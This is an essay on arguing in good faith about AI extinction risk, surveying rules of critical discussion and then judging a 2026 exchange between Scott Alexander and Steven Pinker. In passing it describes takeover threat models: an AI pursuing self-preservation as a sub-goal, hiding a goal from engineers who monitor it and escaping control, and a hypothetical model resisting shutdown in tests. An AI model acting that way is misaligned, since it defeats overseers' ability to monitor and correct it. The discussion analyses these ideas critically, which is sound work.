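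Habermas's discourse ethics extends the idea to morality. He argued that a norm is valid only if it "could meet with the agreement of all those concerned" (Habermas, 1998), and that everyone has to test it from their own point of view, because nobody can reliably do so for other people by imagining their situation. So a company would have to ask the public whether they would accept a one-in-ten chance of death in return for a cure for cancer, and couldn't settle the question privately. Because eight billion people will never hold that discussion, the principle is more useful for noticing who is missing from an argument than for reaching a verdict.

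### Ten rules for a critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst wrote something closer to a rulebook. They belonged to a group at the University of Amsterdam that began work in the 1970s, inspired, according to *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998), by Karl Popper's critical rationalism. They treated argument as a way of resolving a difference of opinion, and a fallacy as a breach of the rules for doing so. Their 2004 version, which ICAR reproduces, comes to this:

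1. Don't stop anyone from putting forward a position or questioning one.
2. Defend your position when somebody asks you to.
3. Attack only positions that the other side has actually taken.
4. Defend your own position with arguments that bear on it.
5. Don't invent unstated assumptions for the other side, or disown yours.
6. Don't misrepresent what both sides accept as a starting point.
7. Don't present invalid reasoning as proof.
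8. If your case isn't a strict proof, use a suitable kind of argument and use it correctly.
9. Give up a position you have failed to defend, and drop a doubt that the other side has answered.
10. Be clear, and don't twist the other side's words.

People in all kinds of disputes try to shift the burden of proof to someone else. van Eemeren et al. (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, quote a Mr Geertsma, who told a Dutch newspaper in 1981 that something must have cost a fortune and the money had to come from somewhere. He said he couldn't prove it and that finding out wasn't his responsibility, but it was, because he had made the allegation. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that estimates of the danger should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. This puts the whole burden of proof on doomers, even though nobody could have survived human extinction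 to record it, and a critic who calls the risk negligible is also making a claim that needs defending. Doomers shift the burden too when they tell critics to prove that AI is safe. They can reasonably propose, as a policy, that a company should show its product is safe before releasing it, but they still have to argue for their own claim that extinction is likely.

Both sides also attack positions that their opponents don't hold. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by Internet of Bugs, presents doomers as certain that a superintelligence will try to destroy us and that we will be unable to stop it. That is a fair description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that the essay draws on, but not of someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk only somewhere above 10 per cent. On the other side, an essay in The Argument takes the phrase "stochastic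 parrots" to mean that AI systems can only repeat their inputs. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues, who coined the phrase in 2021, actually said that language models stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. That claim may also be wrong, but showing that an AI can write a new sentence doesn't refute it.

Subtler trouble comes from misjudging what the other side assumes. Yann LeCun's point that machines have no drive to preserve themselves works only against doomers who assume such a drive. The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights* lists, among the best replies to an earlier essay against doom, the point that agents can be dangerous without survival instincts. The usual reasoning is that being turned off would stop a machine from reaching almost any goal. Doomers sometimes tell critics that they must believe there is something magical about the human brain,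 when the critics may only expect progress to be slow.

The rule about giving up failed positions is probably the hardest to keep. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, segyges complains that the AI landscape has changed but "team doom" has seemingly not changed any of its opinions. The charge is fair against anyone who predicted one kind of AI, got another and never mentioned it, though a team has no single opinion to revise. Critics also fail to acknowledge their mistakes when a system does something they said it couldn't do, and move on to the next thing it can't do.

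Unclear language can hide a disagreement or make people seem to disagree when they don't. Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) describes a group whose members agreed that there was "a very real chance" of some outcome, though one of them meant 20 per cent and another 80. People who warn of a "real chance" of extinction invite the same confusion, as do critics who dismiss AI as "hype", which could mean that people exaggerate its abilities, its dangers or its profits.

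### Restating the other side

The best-known advice on fairness to an opponent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who credited it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Farnam Street's *How Charitable are you Supposed to be When Criticizing the Views* reproduces the four steps from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps*. The critic first restates the opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent thanks them and wishes they had put it that way. The critic then lists points of agreement, especially any that aren't widely shared, and mentions anything they have learned from the opponent. Criticism comes only after these three steps. Rapoport never wrote the rules down in this form. Dennett reconstructed them from memory, as LSE's *Rapoport’s Rules for critically handling literature and reviewing articles* (2017) explains.

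Dennett wanted critics to point out obvious contradictions forcefully, and thought that a heroic but failed search for a defensible reading could do more damage than an angry attack. LSE adds a selfish reason for restraint, which is that critics' own work must meet the standards they set for others. Someone who rejects forecasts of AI catastrophe because nobody can predict technology shouldn't then promise that AI will cure cancer by 2035.

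Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, says that scientists and philosophers almost never obey the first rule, which is to restate an opponent's view so well that they would thank you for it, and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. He values the rule mainly because it saves time for readers who want a quick impression of a debate. The rule is harder to follow when the subject is AI risk. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* argues that there is no single argument to answer, because some experts fear today's language models and others fear designs that don't exist yet. A restatement that one expert would thank you for might baffle another, so it helps to say whose view you are restating.

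A steelman is the strongest version of an opponent's argument, stated by someone who rejects it, and it often improves on what the opponent said. Rob Bensinger, a writer who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, argued in 2022 that this makes steelmanning a poor substitute for understanding people. A critic might improve "AI will probably kill everyone" into "AI could cause serious accidents in power stations", answer that, and believe they had been generous. Someone who made the original claim would reasonably feel ignored. The Amsterdam rules support Bensinger's complaint, because even an improved position is one the other side never took.

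Davis replied that steelmanning is normal, because anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should consider the best argument that it is, whoever thought of it. Understanding a particular doomer matters much less for that purpose. Both of them seem right, but about different tasks. Davis's advice suits someone investigating the question, while someone answering a named person should first answer what that person said and label any improvement as their own.

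It isn't always clear who decides whether a restatement is fair. Sabien thinks most people who attack a straw man sincerely believe it is their opponent's view, because they don't notice their own leap from what the opponent said to what it seems to imply. His own guidelines became the subject of such a quarrel. In *Is “strawmanning” the same thing as “misunderstanding”, though?*, one commenter discusses whether anyone could quote a passage and convince a typical reader that it misrepresented him. That test is a useful check on Rapoport's first rule because it lets a typical reader judge, rather than the offended party, who may never be satisfied.

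### The rationalists' own codes

In a LessWrong post, Sabien named thirteen people whose way of arguing he admired and asked what they did unusually often. His ten guidelines tell people, among other things, to separate what they observed from what they inferred, to say how confident they are, to keep at least two explanations in mind, and to let others restate or retract a clumsy first attempt. Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), also on LessWrong, covers some of the same ground but says more about honesty. He would forbid any attempt to mislead listeners, even by saying true things. He also wants people to concentrate on cruxes and to answer arguments with arguments, never with threats or coercion.

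Sabien's rules don't favour either side of the AI risk debate, and several match rules that van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote with no stake in AI. Critics of the doomers may still question where the rules came from. Sabien's thirteen include Yudkowsky and Soares, so his code partly describes how two leading doomers think they argue. Davis objects instead to the idea of a special code for rationalists. *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* compares such a code to a special class of motors for physicists. Physics explains why any motor works, and the best design depends on the job.

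One reviewer of Bensinger's list thought it wrongly implied that people must always answer an argument with another argument. The reviewer would happily see the Jones Act, an American shipping law, repealed without anyone refuting each of the terrible arguments they believed unions make for it. That seems right about legislation, and Bensinger himself allows people not to reply. People who take part in an honest exchange have duties, but nobody has to join every exchange. People can also openly set terms for an argument without breaching good faith. Glyph (2026), in *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, a programmer's blog post critical of language models, sets conditions for anyone who wants an argument, because the arguments had become upsetting.

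### Retreating to safer ground

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey in 2005 after a kind of medieval castle. The bailey was pleasant land that was hard to defend, and the motte was a cramped tower on a mound beside it. People lived in the bailey and ran to the motte when attackers came. An arguer does the same by making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold one once the challenger has gone.

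A doomer might tell a podcast audience that AI will almost certainly kill us all, then tell a sceptical economist only that nobody can rule it out. A critic might call extinction a fairy tale in a headline, then say under questioning only that present harms deserve attention too. In each case the modest claim is easy to defend but doesn't support the bold one. It is only fair to accuse someone of switching between claims if the same person made both. If Yudkowsky says that doom is nearly certain and Hubinger says it is somewhat likely, they disagree with each other.

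A retreat from a bold claim can also be an honest correction, and Sabien wants people to be free to make those. A listener can find out by asking whether the speaker now withdraws that claim, and then checking whether they repeat it later.

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986, republished as a book in 2005) describes another fault. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it has the effect he wants, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to lead people away from it. A guest who invents a P(doom) of 37 per cent because it sounds well considered is bullshitting, and so is a pundit who declares AI a fad without having looked into it. Neither has to disbelieve what he says, so a ban on lying wouldn't cover either of them. Both break Grice's maxim against saying things without adequate evidence, but a guest who gives a number and says that it is a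 guess does not.

### Does everyone have a hidden motive?

Levi Hedge's *Elements of Logick* included seven rules of "honorable controversy", which ICAR quotes from an 1838 edition. Under these rules, nobody has a right to accuse an adversary of indirect motives, and disputants should regard each other as equal in their desire for truth. In *Assume Bad Faith*, Davis argues that this is hopeless because hidden motives are everywhere. Evolution, he says, shaped people to believe what it benefits them to believe. If bad faith means having hidden motives, almost everyone is guilty of it, and calling one person a bad-faith actor conveys very little.

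Davis's main evidence is that disagreements last. If I think a concert is on Thursday and you have just read on the website that it's on Friday, I change my mind at once. Two equally good students who get different answers to a physics problem both lose confidence until they find the error. In most disputes that people care about, neither side responds this way, and Davis concludes that something other than the search for truth is usually going on.

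The inference is too quick for AI risk, where there is no website to check. One of his readers pointed out that honest people converge reliably only if they start from similar assumptions. A critic who starts from humanity's record of surviving and a doomer who starts from the prospect of machines cleverer than their makers could share all their evidence and still disagree for years. Hidden motives surely make this worse, and each side is quick to find them in the other. May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, thinks that anxiety and anger lead intellectuals to use any argument against AI they can find. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* reports that two critics suspect doomers of rationalising because they reach one conclusion by many different routes. Both charges may be partly true, but neither helps establish how dangerous AI is.

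Davis also says that a listener doesn't need to care much whether a speaker is lying or biased. If you tell me a green apple is red, I end up wrong whether you meant to deceive me or wore tinted glasses. But he concedes that a biased person will often give way to a good enough argument, while a liar keeps lying until he is caught. That difference matters a lot in an exchange because it determines whether there is any point in continuing.

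His practical advice still holds despite these objections. People should normally respond to the argument, not the motive. If they raise a motive, they should name a specific one, which the other person can deny or explain. Davis imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist who argue before a regulator about whether a gas makes birds sad, when they really disagree about whether to build on a wetland. Someone who opposes a data centre because of the noise, but argues about extinction because it sounds weightier, has disguised a conflict in the same way. Saying "you mostly want to stop the building" would help that conversation more than saying "you're in bad faith".

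### Five tests

Nobody can inspect another person's motives, so it makes more sense to judge how people behave in the exchange. The accounts above give us five tests.

1. **The speaker says what they believe.** This is Habermas's claim to sincerity and Grice's maxim against saying what you think false. Bensinger's rule extends it to true statements chosen to mislead. The best evidence is usually whether someone says the same thing to different audiences.
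2. **They state the opposing view so that its holder would accept it.** This is Rapoport's first rule as Dennett gives it, and it is stricter than the Amsterdam rule against attacking positions that nobody took.
3. **They answer the strongest objection.** The duty to defend a position comes from van Eemeren and Grootendorst. Habermas adds that an argument counts as strong only if it has faced severe criticism, so replying to the silliest critic available doesn't discharge the duty.
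4. **They say what would change their mind, and they concede errors openly.** Sabien asks for claims that evidence could show to be false, and for people to walk back falsehoods. The Amsterdam rule about abandoning failed positions requires much the same.
5. **They attack the person only where the person's reliability is the issue.** This follows from the Amsterdam rule of relevance. It is looser than Hedge's ban on personal reflections, because an audience asked to trust somebody's word has reason to ask whether that person is trustworthy.

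Anyone can check the second, third and fifth tests against a transcript. The first is the hardest to check, and outsiders can usually only look for contradictions. The tests require more effort from some people than from others. The head of an AI company who asks the public to accept a risk owes fuller answers than a stranger who posts one comment about it.

Failing a test once proves little. Sabien believes that misunderstandings and small lapses far outnumber real bad faith, and recommends giving people two extra chances. He offers no figures, but you lose little by following this policy, since someone who is deceiving you will probably do it again. *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* argues that people should be free to point out, in public, a pattern of behaviour that systematically distorts a discussion. Other people can also check whether such a pattern exists.

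Some of the strongest evidence of good faith comes when people are honest to their own disadvantage. In *AI doom highlights*, the author admits that he changed his mind about one part of his case after reading the replies, though he now holds another part more firmly. In *Conflicted on AI Politics*, a writer who worries about both catastrophe and unemployment is torn over how hard to push back on bad arguments for conclusions the writer shares. For now the writer keeps objecting, at some risk of annoying allies.

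## Did Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker argue in good faith?

Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker mostly argued in good faith, though each had lapses that the other was right to complain about. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, and Pinker is a Harvard psychologist known for popular books on language and human progress. Both seem to have said what they believed about AI, and they answered each other by name and at length, which is rare in this debate. But Pinker spent part of his reply on scenarios that Alexander's view doesn't depend on, and he has attacked people more than he suggested. Alexander said he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm, and he made one of Pinker's past predictions sound worse than it was.

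### Before the quarrel

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) argued that life has been getting better for most people and that prophets of doom keep failing to notice. In *We’re told to fear robots*, published in Popular Science, he made a similar case and called the robot uprising a myth. He wrote that when pessimists have to admit that life has improved, they compare humanity to a man who falls off a roof and says "so far so good" as he passes each floor.

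Pinker also worried that constant talk of doom makes people give up. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and that they had to concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. This is weak evidence, because gloomy people may agree with gloomy statements in general, and many people who fear doom have responded by lobbying governments.

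*Enlightenment Now* angered some people who study existential risk. Émile Torres, then writing as Phil, published a detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter on existential threats, accusing him of quoting at least two scholars completely out of context and of attacking straw men. Haggstrom (2019), who had loved Pinker's earlier books, complained of misleading rhetoric and "unacceptably bad scholarship". In an article for Salon, Torres also urged readers to comb the book for errors that were hidden, "or perhaps intentionally concealed". Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) quotes the article before giving Pinker's side. Anyone can check a charge of misquotation by looking up the passage, but a hint of intentional concealment is much harder to answer, and adding "perhaps" doesn't make it fairer.

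Pinker's argument with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was friendlier. Aaronson had answered Pinker's questions about information and entropy while Pinker was writing *Enlightenment Now*. In *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson praised the book and said the worst factual error he found was the misspelling of his own name in the preface. Four years later, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) wrote up a dispute that had begun in emails among several people, including Alexander. They were discussing GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and whether later versions would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Unlike Aaronson and Alexander, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, as were the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis and, with some qualification, the cognitive scientist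 Douglas Hofstadter.

Some readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, were disappointed in Pinker, who had mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". They replied that he showed no sign of knowing about instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources helps with almost any goal. One of them charitably suggested he might not have come across it. They were right that the argument doesn't depend on an AI lusting for anything.

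By March 2023 Pinker was criticising how doomers reason as well as what they conclude. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that they start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. He called their discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI. He didn't put numbers to such a chain until November 2026, after Alexander had lost patience with him.

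### A challenge and a refusal

On 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Alexander told Pinker on X that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". Alexander wrote that Pinker's next step was to defend his position in public against someone who would push back, and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time.

Six days later Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined. He said that he believed in defending ideas against criticism, but that formal debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport. He gave several reasons:

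- They reduce a complex issue to two sides.
- They favour people who are good at zingers and gotchas.
- They bring out the psychology of dominance, so that the speakers compete for status.
- The result depends on who happens to be in the audience.
- If money is at stake, people should bet on predictions that someone can verify, and an audience's change of heart isn't one.

Pinker had taken part in only one such debate, in which he and the writer Matt Ridley argued against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anybody had learned much.

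The point about bets is the most useful of these, because some of the two men's disagreements about what AI will be able to do involve specific dates. An organiser could solve the audience problem by dropping the vote. In any case, Pinker did not use his objections to avoid the argument. He gave his reasons for doubting the doomers and invited Alexander to answer them, which is close to what Alexander had demanded.

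Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and said he felt a little guilty about the podcasters and debating societies who had been pestering Pinker on his behalf. But he had proposed a debate to challenge Pinker's conduct rather than to find the truth. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable", and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage, asking "Really?" after each sentence. He would answer Pinker's arguments first, out of obligation, and then turn to Pinker's honour.

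### Can intelligence keep growing?

Alexander first answered Pinker's argument about intelligence. Pinker had written that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, and then to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

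Alexander replied that his case doesn't depend on anything so grand. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass us. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no compelling reason to expect that to happen at today's level or just below human level.

He then went through Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker began doubting further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Marcus noticed that the models failed at sums a small child could do, such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander said that bigger models would be able to do them, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do these sums, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question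 about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker remarked that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

The 2022 guess was wrong and the 2023 remark looks bad in hindsight, so Alexander had a strong enough case without exaggerating. But he exaggerated by summarising the series as a belief, at each stage, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. The 2023 remark doesn't fit that summary, because someone can doubt that AI will improve exponentially and still expect it to improve.

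Alexander also answers the objection that intelligence isn't one thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats and across species of primates and birds. He says it holds for AI too, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

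The pattern in AI is good evidence that abilities tend to improve together, but weaker evidence about any particular untested ability, such as running a secret weapons programme for several years. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) asks "Smarter at what?", which is a good question for both men. Alexander can't answer it just by pointing to the next GPT, but it shouldn't reassure Pinker much, because an AI needs to surpass us only at the skills that matter for taking control.

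According to Robbins, Pinker argued in his November reply that intelligence is a mechanism, not an elixir. He is surely right that however clever you are, you can't know how a new drug affects the liver if nobody has tried it. This limits how fast an AI could learn about the world, and it counts against stories in which a machine deduces everything in an afternoon. But human scientists work under the same limit and have still learned how to build nuclear weapons, and an AI can run experiments or ask people to run them. A better argument for Pinker's side might be that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker that began with an article making that case. On that view, AI can keep getting smarter, as Alexander says, but each improvement adds less to its power than the one before.

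### Six links and 30 per cent

Pinker's long reply came out on 23 November. He directed Alexander's question, "Really?", at the doomers, starting with *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander co-wrote. Pinker noted that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three, higher than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

An abridged Chinese translation, 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), follows him through a catalogue of catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns our bodies into raw material for paperclips. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, by Alexander's summary, an AI releases a disease that gives its victims an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Pinker then lists what he thinks would have to happen for AI to kill everyone:

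1. An AI appears that can invent rocket-propelled nanobacteria, which spread on the jet stream and kill on a timer.
2. It forms the goal, or sub-goal, of killing every man, woman and child.
3. It hides this from the engineers who test and monitor it, and escapes human control.
4. It acquires the means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on islands and in submarines and bunkers.
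5. It overcomes governments, armies, health services, other AI systems and everyone who would like to stay alive.
6. It carries out the whole plan perfectly in a world full of surprises.

He says each link needs a probability of about 82 per cent for the total to reach 30 per cent. The arithmetic is right, since 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.30. The point is also a useful challenge to Alexander, who should be able to say which links he finds that likely.

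It is less damaging than it looks, though, because the 82 per cent is a kind of average and the links needn't all be equally strong. Two at 60 per cent and four at 95 would give about 29. Each figure also assumes that the earlier links have already happened, and an AI that has secretly acquired weapons able to reach people in bunkers has already done much of what it needs to overcome resistance. The first link is the weakest part of Pinker's list. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people with biological weapons and drones, so Alexander's own scenario doesn't need the nanobacteria. The last link is also too demanding, because a plan can go wrong in places and still kill everyone.

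The other disputes were shorter. Pinker is reassured that machines depend on chips and electricity that people supply, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over control, according to Robbins. They also disagree about whether a machine could suffer. Alexander points to a "pain vector" inside one and compares sceptics to surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic, while Pinker calls concern for a machine's suffering "depraved". Pinker also objects to putting numbers on doom at all, which is slightly inconsistent with his own figure of 82 per cent, though he uses it only to test Alexander's.

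Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. The introduction to the Chinese translation says that both think AI could do serious harm and support measures to make it safer. It says they disagree about how likely extinction is, and about whether governments should deal first with a hypothetical final disaster or with dangers they can already identify. Robbins complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are quarrelling about.

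### "Us" and "you"

Alexander had also accused Pinker of personal attacks. In another post on 20 September, he wrote that Pinker's main contributions to public discussion had been "to say, or to boost other people saying" that doomers feared AI only because they were male and that nobody could trust them because they lived "unconventional lifestyles". He accused Pinker of also spreading the claims that their beliefs were insensitive to people worried about nearer risks, that they were paranoid and that the right response was to laugh them out of the room, along with "every other dirty attack he can think of". According to Pinker, in 网易's translation, Alexander's October letter came with a list of disagreements going back fifteen years.

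Pinker was puzzled by the accusation. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He wrote that he had never criticised Alexander or publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". He still thought most doomer scenarios were preposterous, but said that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

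That principle is right, and it covers the word "preposterous", but not the whole complaint. Alexander wrote that Pinker had called *us* paranoid, and Pinker answered that he had never said so about *you*, but a person can insult a group without naming anyone in it. Most of the remarks on Alexander's list are also about people. Telling a doomer that he is frightened only because he is a man offers an explanation of his belief but no reason to think it false.

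Pinker's 2023 comments are harder to classify. He wrote that people who worry about AI share a bad epistemic habit "(not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationality and effective altruism communities. Alexander is among the best-known writers in the rationality community. Pinker explained the habit, so that part is fair criticism of how people reason. The aside about membership adds only guilt by association. His line about alpha males describes an imaginary machine, not the people who fear it, though a man who fears AI could easily take it personally.

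Pinker also shared other people's posts. Sharing a post doesn't always mean endorsing every word, but it does show the post to one's followers, and Pinker has many. If a post insults people and they object, whoever shared it should defend the insult or disown it, not just say that someone else wrote it.

### Judging both men by the same tests

Both do well on sincerity. Pinker has expressed much the same doubts in a bestseller, in emails among friends and in open letters. He had also praised Alexander before. Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, ranked Alexander's writing above 99 per cent of the opinion pieces in the mainstream media. Pinker's claim that he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander needs the most charitable reading, since Aaronson's account of 2022 put them on opposite sides. Pinker may have meant that he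 had never singled Alexander out.

Alexander was, if anything, too candid. On the day of the challenge, he had already written that he didn't think "this is a rationalist value", apparently referring to public debate, so he didn't pretend the debate was a search for truth and then reveal another purpose in October. He was openly hostile, but that isn't bad faith if bad faith means hiding one's real reasons.

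Alexander and Pinker have a more mixed record of representing each other accurately. Alexander copied out Pinker's argument about intelligence before replying to it, so readers can check the reply against the original. His summary of the predictions was less careful. Pinker quoted *AI 2027* directly, and it was fair to hold Alexander to a forecast he had helped to write. But after giving Alexander's odds of extinction as one in three, Pinker said that Alexander had given no dates, and that 2027, then six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year. A reader would take this to mean the year of extinction, but 2027 is when the forecast expects AI to become superhuman. The passage at the top of Pinker's own essay has the killing start in mid-2030. The one-in-three estimate comes from a post by Alexander called *Why I Am Not As Much Of A Doomer*, but few people would guess from Pinker's catalogue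 that Alexander had set himself apart from the gloomiest forecasters.

One test of good faith is whether they answered the strongest objections. Alexander went through Pinker's arguments in order and dealt with the obvious objection that intelligence might not be a single thing. Pinker made some progress. His 2026 list includes a possibility that readers had accused him of ignoring in 2022, that an AI might kill people as a "sub-goal", a step towards another goal. But much of the list is easy to ridicule, and refuting the paperclip scenario doesn't refute Alexander's modest claim that the models keep getting better. Four days after the reply appeared, Pinker went on Shermer's podcast (*AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, 2026) to discuss, among other things, whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, though most doomers would say that it needn't.

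Alexander conceded that staged debates are a bad way to find the truth, although he had just asked for one. Pinker apologised for giving offence but was slower to admit a failed prediction. In his September restatement of his argument about intelligence, he referred readers to the 2022 exchange without mentioning that his guess about the models had been wrong. He could have said so in one sentence without giving up his point about experiments. A doomer can at least see from his six links what to argue for.

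Alexander was worse than Pinker about personal attacks in the letters themselves. Pinker's letters were courteous, whatever he had said or shared elsewhere. Alexander had some justification for discussing Pinker's reliability, because many people trust a famous psychologist on whether to worry, and a record of poor predictions is relevant to that. But being wrong about GPT-4 isn't dishonourable. To show that Pinker's writing was dishonourable, Alexander would need evidence that Pinker knew better or didn't care whether he was right. Alexander's wish to watch Pinker squirm had nothing to do with Pinker's reliability.

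*Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, includes a passage from Alexander's 2019 essay "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out" in which he gave better advice. He was addressing people who say they lost all respect for Pinker after he said stupid things about AI, and he asked why they were worrying about respect at all, since Pinker wasn't their father or their youth pastor. He told them to treat Pinker as a black box that sometimes produces ideas, taking the good ones and quickly rejecting the bad ones. The advice was for readers looking for ideas, and someone who thinks a famous author is talking the public out of a real danger has more reason to care about his standing. Still, the part of the October letter about GPT-3 and the trophies follows the 2019 advice fairly closely, and it damaged Pinker's case more than anything the letter said about his honour.

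## When is it fair to question an opponent's motives?

It is fair to question an opponent's motives when they ask you to take their word for something. When they give you an argument you can check yourself, their motives don't matter, because you can judge the argument directly. Steven Pinker's failed predictions, for example, are a reason to trust his forecasts less, but they don't affect whether his argument that even a superintelligence would need to run experiments is sound.

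### Kinds of ad hominem

An ad hominem is a reply aimed at the person who argues instead of at the argument. People often call every such reply a fallacy. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton disagreed in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), because a person's credibility is sometimes the very thing at issue, as when a barrister asks a witness who paid for his flight. Walton distinguished several kinds:

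- Abuse attacks somebody's character. A critic calls doomers cranks.
- A circumstantial ad hominem points to a conflict between what people say and what they do. The head of an AI company warns of extinction and keeps building AI.
- A charge of bias points to something the speaker stands to gain, such as a rise in the price of their shares.
- Poisoning the well rules a speaker out in advance, so that nothing they say afterwards can count.
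- *Tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", answers an accusation by returning it.

Accusing an opponent of bias is often reasonable, but poisoning the well almost never is, because it leaves the opponent no way to get people to listen again.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made fun of a related mistake in a 1941 essay. His imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, aged five, hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver realises that he need never refute anybody again, since he can assume that they are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism. (Alexander accuses Pinker of spreading much the same explanation of doomers.)

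Lewis objected to explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. Suppose he works out that he has a lot of money in the bank, and you suspect wishful thinking. You can't find out whether he's right by studying his psychology, so you have to do the sum yourself. It only makes sense to ask why he got it wrong after you've found a mistake.

The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail, but that is no reason to doubt the structure. A belief's origin does matter when the belief has no other support. If you fear AI only because you saw *The Terminator*, you don't have a good reason for your fear. But this doesn't show that AI is safe, which is usually what people who bring up the film are trying to argue.

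### The same shares, two different claims

Suppose an engineer owns shares in an AI company that is about to go public. She announces that in the company's unpublished tests, its new model never resisted being switched off. She also publishes a proof of an old mathematical conjecture, written so that a computer program can check every line. Each announcement could raise the value of her shares by the same amount.

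The engineer's shares matter on Monday because they can make her announcement weaker evidence that the model passed. Imagine 100 such models, 50 of which really passed, and suppose that any tester would announce every real pass. If a disinterested tester also wrongly announces a pass for 2 of the 50 failures, 50 of those 52 announcements are true, or 96 per cent. If the engineer does so for 25 of the failures, only 67 per cent of her announcements are true. If she would announce a pass whatever happened, her announcement leaves the chance of a real pass at 50 per cent, where it started. So a motive can remove a statement's value as evidence, but it doesn't normally make the statement evidence for the opposite, and it would be a mistake to conclude from her shares that the model must have resisted.

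If a researcher owns shares that would gain from her result, that doesn't affect whether her proof is valid. Any gap in the proof would be there no matter who wrote it.

Real announcements often mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they mostly have to take on trust. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Anthropic benefits if people think its models are formidable. But cryptographers could assess the attack without trusting the company, and experts noted that it would need an impractical amount of computing power. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's account, however, of how much its staff helped the models.

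Most people can't check a proof, so they trust whoever did, and they can reasonably ask what the checkers stand to gain. The checkers' verdict is much more trustworthy if some of them would have been glad to find a mistake. Someone with an interest in the outcome can also mislead you with true facts by leaving out an important one. Checking the facts they give won't tell you what is missing, so a motive is a good reason to look for omissions. And since nobody has time to check everything, it's sensible to let motives influence what you read first, as long as you don't assume an argument is wrong because you chose to put it off.

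It is often fair to question motives in the AI debate, because so much of the evidence is inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen mention reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Outsiders can't examine those models, so they have to ask why the employees would say this and whether they would say it if it weren't true.

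### Marketing and regulatory capture

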